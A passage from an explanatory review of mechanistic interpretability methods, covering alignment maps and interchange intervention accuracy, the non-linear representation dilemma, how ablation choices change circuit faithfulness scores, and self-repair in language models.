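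A random transformer's activations can still encode which names appeared and in what order. The map has enough capacity to compute the answer from that information and then produce activations that make the model output it, so in these cases IIA measures what the map has learned.

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the ground truth, usually missing, was known. Let p, q and r each represent whether one pair of objects matches. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always agree, but computing them as written involves different intermediate steps. They trained one network to store "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer, and another to store q and "p or r". They then froze both networks and tested each for both algorithms.

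| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | About 75% | Almost 100% |
| q and (p or r) | The same | About 100% | 100% |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | About 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm in both networks, and the non-linear map could not distinguish between them. This is good evidence for linear maps, but the test favours them because Sutter and colleagues forced each network during training to keep its variables in separate neurons, an arrangement a linear map can easily find.

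### A small map that misleads

A much simpler map than the one in the proof can also mislead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The circuit stores the answer in d₂ and copies d₂ to the output. It also records in d₁ whether the first pair matches, but no other part of the circuit reads d₁.

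Suppose we replace d₂ with a new coordinate e, which is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. We can always tell from e whether the second pair matches. The circuit now seems to contain both comparisons, as the two-step algorithm requires.

Suppose the first pair in the base input matches and the second does not, so d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and e = 0. We replace d₁ with 0 from a source input and leave e unchanged. Because e = 0 means that d₁ and d₂ differ, converting back must set d₂ to 1. The output changes to "true", as the two-step algorithm predicts when neither pair matches. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, although the circuit does not use d₁. The effect comes from d₂, which the conversion changed along with d₁.

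### The non-linear representation dilemma

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable in a linear subspace of their activations. If a network stores a variable in another way, a linear map will miss it and the researcher may reject a correct algorithm. But a map flexible enough to find the variable may also fit algorithms the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

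How serious this problem is depends on how often networks use non-linear encodings. The clearest examples come from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the size of the vector along that direction. The researchers call these layered encodings "onions". *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that rotation-based DAS and sparse autoencoders compute a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line, whereas circles require measuring an angle and onions a magnitude.

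Circular features are a less serious problem for DAS than onion representations. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues call such features linear but multi-dimensional, because the circle lies within a linear subspace. DAS can swap that whole subspace if the researcher allows it enough dimensions.

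Geiger and colleagues also write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. This somewhat supports linear maps, but much of the research they review assumed linearity, so it would have missed a counterexample.

The same dilemma arose in an older dispute about probes. A flexible probe may do the computation itself, while a simple one may miss a property that is present. Researchers proposed several remedies around 2020, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, plots of a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and measures of how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. None settled how powerful a probe should be.

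An alignment map is learned, like a probe, so interventions that rely on one can have the same problem even though they test whether the network uses the information. The map can also steer the network to the desired output, because it writes new activations, whereas a probe only reads them.

### Generalisation as a test

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It needs complete knowledge of the network and an entry for every mixture of inputs, and the theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. This suggests testing the map on inputs unlike those used to train it.

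They trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, using the 410-million-weight Pythia model. On the random model, even complex maps now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. The paper's main text mentions only the failure, but the contrast matters more because testing on new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not.

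New inputs do not always expose a bad map, however, because a map can generalise well while itself performing the computation attributed to the network. In the equality experiments, the objects were random lists of numbers, with new lists drawn for the test. The non-linear map still scored over 80% on a random network and fitted both rival algorithms in the experiment with known mechanisms. It had probably learned a way to compare any lists of numbers, including new ones. Names, by contrast, are arbitrary labels, so what a map learns about "John" may not help it with "Juana".

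Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They see the theorem as a stronger form of an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we may match physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that even this causal requirement is too weak when the map is unrestricted.

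Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, since we can use an unrestricted map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But the map may not provide a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour in new circumstances. For example, if a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

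This is a reasonable standard, but adopting it concedes the main point. If the minimal sense of implementation is very easy to satisfy, a high IIA under a flexible map is not enough to support a mechanistic interpretation. The reply also doesn't specify which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task.

### Limits on complexity

Another possible guide is how complex a map has to be before it fits. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer non-linear map had an IIA close to 100% before and throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% later in training, and the linear map came close only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy.

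Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map was tracking the real mechanism, but write that they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task.

One result from their experiments with p, q and r is even harder to interpret. In a network that was free to find its own solution, linear IIA for "(p and q) or (q and r)" rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while non-linear IIA stayed close to 100%. The network may have moved the variables into a non-linear encoding, as Sutter and colleagues suggest, but it may equally have stopped using the algorithm. Non-linear IIA would be high in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

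Control tasks, which Arora and colleagues brought to causal abstraction in 2024, can help calibrate a score. A researcher could invent an algorithm with an arbitrary intermediate variable, train the same kind of map for it, and compare its IIA with that of the proposed algorithm. But if the map is unrestricted and the invented algorithm solves the task, the theorem implies that it can also score 100%, so the comparison is useful only when the map is limited enough to fail.

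*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds a limit into its definition of a network's representations, which uses only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. Such a bound addresses a weakness seen in the equality network, where a map could recover the first object only by magnifying differences as small as 0.0003. The bound does not make the choice of map unique, as the paper notes, and it excludes all non-linear encodings.

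Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding which maps to allow case by case. If there is reason to think that the network encodes a variable linearly, they advise using linear maps. Otherwise, they think researchers must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the type and size of the map.

### Re-encodings that preserve an abstraction

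Limits on complexity count against all non-linear maps, even harmless ones. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a correct abstraction and ask which changes of representation are certain to preserve it. They assume that each concept has its own group of coordinates, called a block. Some training methods guarantee block identifiability, which means that they recover each block as a whole but leave the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside them undetermined.

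Zaghw and colleagues prove that we can apply any reversible change within a block, linear or not, and then reorder the coordinates without breaking any abstraction built on the blocks, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

Their simplest counterexample has two bits, x₁ and x₂, each holding one concept. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the value we write depends on the current input. The first concept also no longer has its own block, because we need both y₁ and y₂ to recover it. The re-encoding of d₁ and d₂ in Geiger and colleagues' circuit mixes two variables in the same way.

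The result shows that mixing between blocks matters more than linearity. A rotation that mixes two blocks can destroy an abstraction even though it is linear, while a complicated non-linear change inside one block leaves the abstraction intact. Mixing does not always break a given abstraction, though. If a concept depends only on whether two bits differ, flipping both bits whenever some bit in another block is 1 leaves the concept unchanged. The theorem guarantees only that such a change will break some other abstraction built on the same blocks.

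Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with small autoencoders trained separately on the same synthetic data. They changed one concept by editing its block in a reference model, then transferred the edit to other models by fitting a map between matching blocks. Four of the ten other models reconstructed the data well enough to include, and in those the normalised squared error after a transferred edit was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. The data suited the method because the researchers generated them from two separate blocks and used the known concept values to match blocks to concepts.

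For a trained language model, nobody can start from a correct abstraction or a known division into blocks, so the theorem cannot rule out a map like the one in Sutter and colleagues' proof. The theorem is more useful when researchers already have good evidence for an interpretation and want to know whether it still holds in another model's coordinates.

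## Ablation tests and the choices that change their results

Ablation tests check a claim about where in a network a computation happens. They need no alignment map, because they do not test which algorithm the network uses. If a circuit produces a behaviour, the network should still show that behaviour after researchers disable everything outside the circuit. The result is usually a single percentage, but it can change drastically depending on which of the many ways of disabling part of a network researchers choose, so it may be no easier to interpret than an IIA.

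### How the test works

The researcher runs the full model on an input and records the output, then runs it on the same input while replacing the activation of every component outside the circuit with a value that lacks the information the task requires. Components inside the circuit compute as usual from the inputs they receive. The closer the second output is to the first, the more faithful the circuit.

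For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, the usual score is the logit difference recovered:

100 × (F_right − F_wrong) / (M_right − M_wrong)

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 11, and ablating everything outside the circuit changes these to 13 and 10. The logit difference falls from 4 to 3, so the circuit recovers 75% of the original difference. For the IOI circuit, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's differed from it by 0.46, which gives Wang and colleagues' figure of 87%.

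Many later papers also subtract a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the performance measure, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. If the fully ablated model in our example still favours "Mary" by 1, the score is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 67%. The circuit and the runs are the same as before, and only the formula has changed.

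### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit may still be only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that leaves out C₂ is wrong about how the model works.

They therefore also require completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same parts. Let F(C) now be the average logit difference of a circuit C. For any set K of components in C, the incompleteness score is

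|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every K. If we take C₁ as the circuit and remove all of it, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through C₂. The large score exposes the omission.

Nobody can check every K, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one component at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference, so the IOI circuit is not complete. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

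Minimality means that a circuit has no idle parts. For each component v there should be some set K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is necessary because of redundancy. In the example, removing one component of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing while C₂ still works, but it destroys the behaviour once C₂ is gone. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

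A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness should be tested alongside these other criteria. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with no Backup or Negative Name Movers and only some of the other heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so it was more faithful. But removing random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

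Some recent papers use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the ideal score is 0, meaning that the model does no better without the circuit than with everything ablated. This test is much easier to run than a search over subsets because it takes only one experiment, but it is also much easier to pass.

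### What each kind of ablation removes

An activation contains information specific to the input and information shared by all inputs of that kind. Types of ablation differ in how much of each they remove and what they replace it with.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything, including what never varies | Later components may rely on the usual average |
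| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | What varies across that set | The average may be a value the component never produces |
| Resample | The component's value on another input | What differs between the two inputs | Adds information about the other input |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | Everything about the particular input | Researchers fit the constant to the task |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. If a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, later components will have adapted to a value near 10, and replacing the output with zero may disrupt them even when the head does nothing for the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

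The results of mean ablation depend on which inputs are used to compute the average. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, known as the ABC distribution. They also averaged separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

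Mean ablation can still put the network in an unnatural state. For example, if a component outputs +1 and −1 equally often, its mean is 0, which it never outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges this objection but uses mean ablation anyway, partly because it leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching.

Resample ablation uses only values that the component produces on real inputs, but those values can mislead the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input, which is what researchers want to measure. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement value itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or conflict with information from other components. For example, an S-Inhibition Head's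 output from a sentence with the names in the other order could make the Name Movers attend less to "Mary". The model would then perform worse than if it had no information about which name to avoid.

Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation. It replaces a component's activation with a constant a*, chosen so that the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to the full model's:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M)

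Here A is the component and L measures the difference between two predictions. a* has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it with gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, starts from the component's mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps.

No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than a*. Among fixed values, including zero and the mean, a* does the least average damage. The expected damage from a randomly chosen replacement is an average over many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from a*. Any additional damage from these methods must therefore be spoofing, because a* conveys no more about the input than they do.

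On the IOI task, spoofing accounted for most of the measured damage. Optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation for the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small. An importance score based on zero ablation would therefore mostly measure an effect unrelated to the component's role.

Whole circuits also look better under optimal ablation. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 edges (connections between components), the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Li and Janson also found that the manual IOI circuit is close to the best for its size under optimal ablation, while under the other methods a search finds smaller circuits with about 85% less loss. They take this as support for their method, since the manual circuit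 came from a careful study of the mechanism. This assumes that the manual circuit is right, which weakens the argument. Learned constants may also make up for some of what a circuit lacks, because they can contain information that helps on IOI sentences in general, though not information about a particular sentence.

### The six choices

The replacement value is one of several choices that affect a score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all six the same way.

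| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

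Ablating a node changes the output that every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Edge ablation is therefore the stricter test of a circuit's wiring, because it stops retained heads from passing information along connections outside the circuit. Ablating whole paths is stricter still, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

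In five Pythia models, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component that sends a signal in the circuit than when they kept only the circuit's own edges. Much of the apparent success in the first case came from connections outside the proposed explanation.

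The last two choices, direction and set, combine into four tests. Starting from a normal run, the researcher can ablate the circuit, which should destroy performance, or ablate everything else, which should preserve it. Starting from a run on a corrupted input, the researcher can restore the circuit's normal activations, which should bring performance back, or restore everything else, which should not. Restoring the circuit differs from ablating everything else because the normal signal can leave the restored circuit and travel through other connections. A circuit can therefore pass the restoration test even when the result depends on components it leaves out.

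### The IOI circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test while varying these choices. The original setting gave 87%, but other reasonable settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions specified in the circuit, also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and specific positions, so edge ablation at specific positions best matches their hypothesis. With mean ablation, that setting gave a median score well over 100%,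 so the circuit does not closely reproduce the model's behaviour even in the test that best matches its description.

Details that papers seldom discuss also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences in the average, and the original test used about seven per template. It was higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first than for those where it comes second.

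Other circuits were similarly sensitive, including one in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete in a different sport and steer the model towards that sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling but much better with mean ablation. The researchers who found it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit, so these results do not refute them.

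### Averages and near-zero denominators

Even with all six choices fixed, researchers can average over prompts in two ways. They can average the logit differences and then divide, as Wang and colleagues did, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. An invented example with two prompts shows how much the results can differ.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
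| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 500% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.1 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 288% |

On the real IOI data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The middle half of the scores for single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

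*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the extreme scores to the formula. It defines faithfulness as the circuit's change in output between a corrupted and a normal input, divided by the full model's change, and unfaithfulness as the distance of that ratio from 1. If the full model's change is 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.042, the ratio is 21 and the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.04.

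In one of their examples, GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. They searched for a separate circuit for each sentence, so a poor score could not come from averaging over different sentences. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. A larger circuit should be closer to the full model, so this jump is hard to interpret as a real failure. Unfaithfulness was highest on the sentences where the changes in the full model were smallest, but the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smallest on those same sentences.

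Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign" and recommend averaging before dividing, which gives less weight to prompts on which the model's response is tiny. This is a good defence of the original IOI calculation and explains the outliers, but it doesn't explain why a circuit recovers 60% on one ordinary prompt and 110% on another. Small differences can also matter when the model is nearly undecided, because they can change which answer it ranks first.

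Another proposal is to prevent the score from falling below 0. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, so they have no other questions to average over. They divide the gap between circuit and model by the model's change from the corrupted to the normal question, subtract the result from 1, and set any negative score to 0.

In their examples from a multiple-choice marketing test, performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question the model scored −0.04 and the circuit 0.10, and the older formula gave 215%. On another the model scored 0.96 and the circuit −0.13. The new measure gives both circuits 0, although the first differs from the model by 0.14 and the second by 1.09. Limiting the score removes the absurd values but keeps the small denominator, so it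 can't distinguish a small error from a large one.

### When the right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues argue that none of these settings is the single correct one for a trained network. Their argument uses a model whose mechanism they know because it comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer.

The program computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. One connection runs directly from the input to an attention head, and the head uses it only to get each token's position.

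Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the type of ablation. The position signal is the same in every input, so resampling replaces it with an identical one. The output doesn't change, and the connection is unnecessary by that test. Zero ablation erases the signal and the program fails, so the connection is essential under zero ablation.

This had already caused confusion. Conmy and colleagues, who developed the circuit discovery method ACDC in 2023, had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. But they tested three discovery methods that used or approximated resampling, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for resampling instead and adapted all three methods to work with edges, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

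They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In IOI, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should use zero ablation. Mean ablation over ABC sentences keeps that mechanism running, because every ABC sentence also calls for a name, so it isolates the choice between the two names. Both approaches are legitimate, but they identify different circuits.

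The same dependence appears in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits by resampling from corrupted prompts. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The claim that a circuit completes the task is therefore incomplete without the ablation method, although the two failures don't show that the circuits were wrong under resampling.

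### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Discovery methods use faithfulness to choose among candidate circuits, so an unreliable score can make them choose the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more behaviour. Their faithfulness score was the divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the model. They also tested each circuit on separate prompts, usually by measuring how often its answers matched the full model's, including when the model was wrong. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit that did worse on these prompts had the better faithfulness score.

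In the first experiment they altered published circuits instead of running a discovery method, replacing anything from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Resampling misranked 4.4% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse in behaviour.

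However, zero ablation was more reliable than mean ablation in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its altered versions. Its misranking rate was 3.9%, compared with 33.9% for mean ablation.

The second experiment used circuits from four automated methods. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models.

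| Method | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss in behaviour, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The resampling results look less alarming in the last column, which covers only misranked pairs. Geng and colleagues tested behaviour on 100 prompts with three replacement inputs each, so a loss of one or two points is about three to six answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, and some might change order on another set of prompts. But some errors were serious. Among the altered circuits in the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

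The behaviour measure is also limited, because observing a circuit's behaviour requires intervening on the rest of the network, and Geng and colleagues do this by resampling. When they call a circuit worse, they mean that it agrees with the model less often under resampling. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. This problem doesn't affect the misrankings under resampling, because both measurements use the same kind of ablation. The two measurements still capture different quantities, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and yet give a different first answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

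Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. Components inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and when the ablation changes those signals, the circuit may compute something different than it does in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts, restored the original signals on some of the ablated connections, and recalculated the faithfulness scores. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections on one set of prompts and checked the successful ones on the other.

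In 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling, some selection reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the altered signals contributed to these misrankings, though the 100 pairs are not a random sample. Restoring signals does not provide a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit would have to compute itself.

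Another source of distortion is self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation, as the Backup Name Movers do.

### What an ablation score supports

A high score can also hide a systematic failure, because it averages over prompts that the model mostly gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the manual IOI circuit separately on the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and on the few it gets wrong.

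| Ablation | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

With mean or optimal ablation, the circuit almost always gives the right name, even when the model doesn't. So although it is a good account of how to solve the task, it explains the model's errors poorly. The model tends to make errors when the two names have similar logits, which would make those errors harder to reproduce. But the circuit still reproduced errors less well when Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers whose logits were equally close.

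Much of the missing behaviour came from attention heads outside the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit, the share of the model's errors that it reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The model made 225 errors on the 26,000 new sentences, so the improvement would barely change a score averaged over all of them.

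A low score is also ambiguous, because the circuit may lack something important or the replacement values may have disrupted parts that work normally in the intact model. If the score rises sharply under optimal ablation, disruption is the more likely explanation, although the learned constants may also contribute to the rise.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the 26 heads at their specified positions, together with the intact MLP layers, produced 87% of the model's average logit difference. This result covers only sentences from their 15 templates, with the other attention heads fixed at their average for ABC sentences of the same template. It is evidence that the 26 heads carry most of the information needed to choose between the two names. It does not show that they follow the three-step algorithm, because the test would give the same result for any other account of what those heads compute.

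## When the network's reaction to an intervention misleads

Interventions alter a network's state, but the interpretation being tested describes how the network normally works. This can lead to two opposite errors. A component that normally performs most of a computation can seem unimportant if other components compensate for its loss. A component can also seem to have a role it doesn't have if the altered state triggers a computation that never happens in normal use.

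### Self-repair

The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are an example of the first error. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

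McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes its output from the input to later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

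Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate two different explanations that a total effect of zero can have. The output is y = x + f, where x is a component and f responds to it. Suppose x is normally 3. In self-repair, f is normally 0 but becomes 3 if we set x to 0, so y stays at 3. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, but x normally supplies the output only in the first.

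Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

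Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair does not involve another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, and no other component reacts, then

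change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor is enough to produce nearly all the repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in real models LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a meaningful average.

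Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of what a head adds. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.35, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.15. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

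Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is a limited problem for circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out even if ablation understates their effect. This is reasonable for typical heads, but ablation could easily miss a component when repair is almost complete, as it is for the Name Movers.

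### Finding the backups

Backup heads are hard to find by ablating components one at a time, because removing an idle backup from the intact model does no more harm than removing an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once with the Name Movers in place and once after removing them. A head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second, as in this table with invented effects.

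| Head | Effect with Name Movers present | Effect with Name Movers removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant head | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head that matters either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The real method measures effects as changes across all the model's logits, weighted by the model's output probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

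Gong and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified eight Backup Name Movers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model gave 0.60, the best of the other intact-model methods gave 0.67, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.94.

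The AUC overstates how good the ranking is. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are backups, so a few irrelevant heads near the top barely lower it. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.56, still far better than the 0.10 of the best intact-model method.

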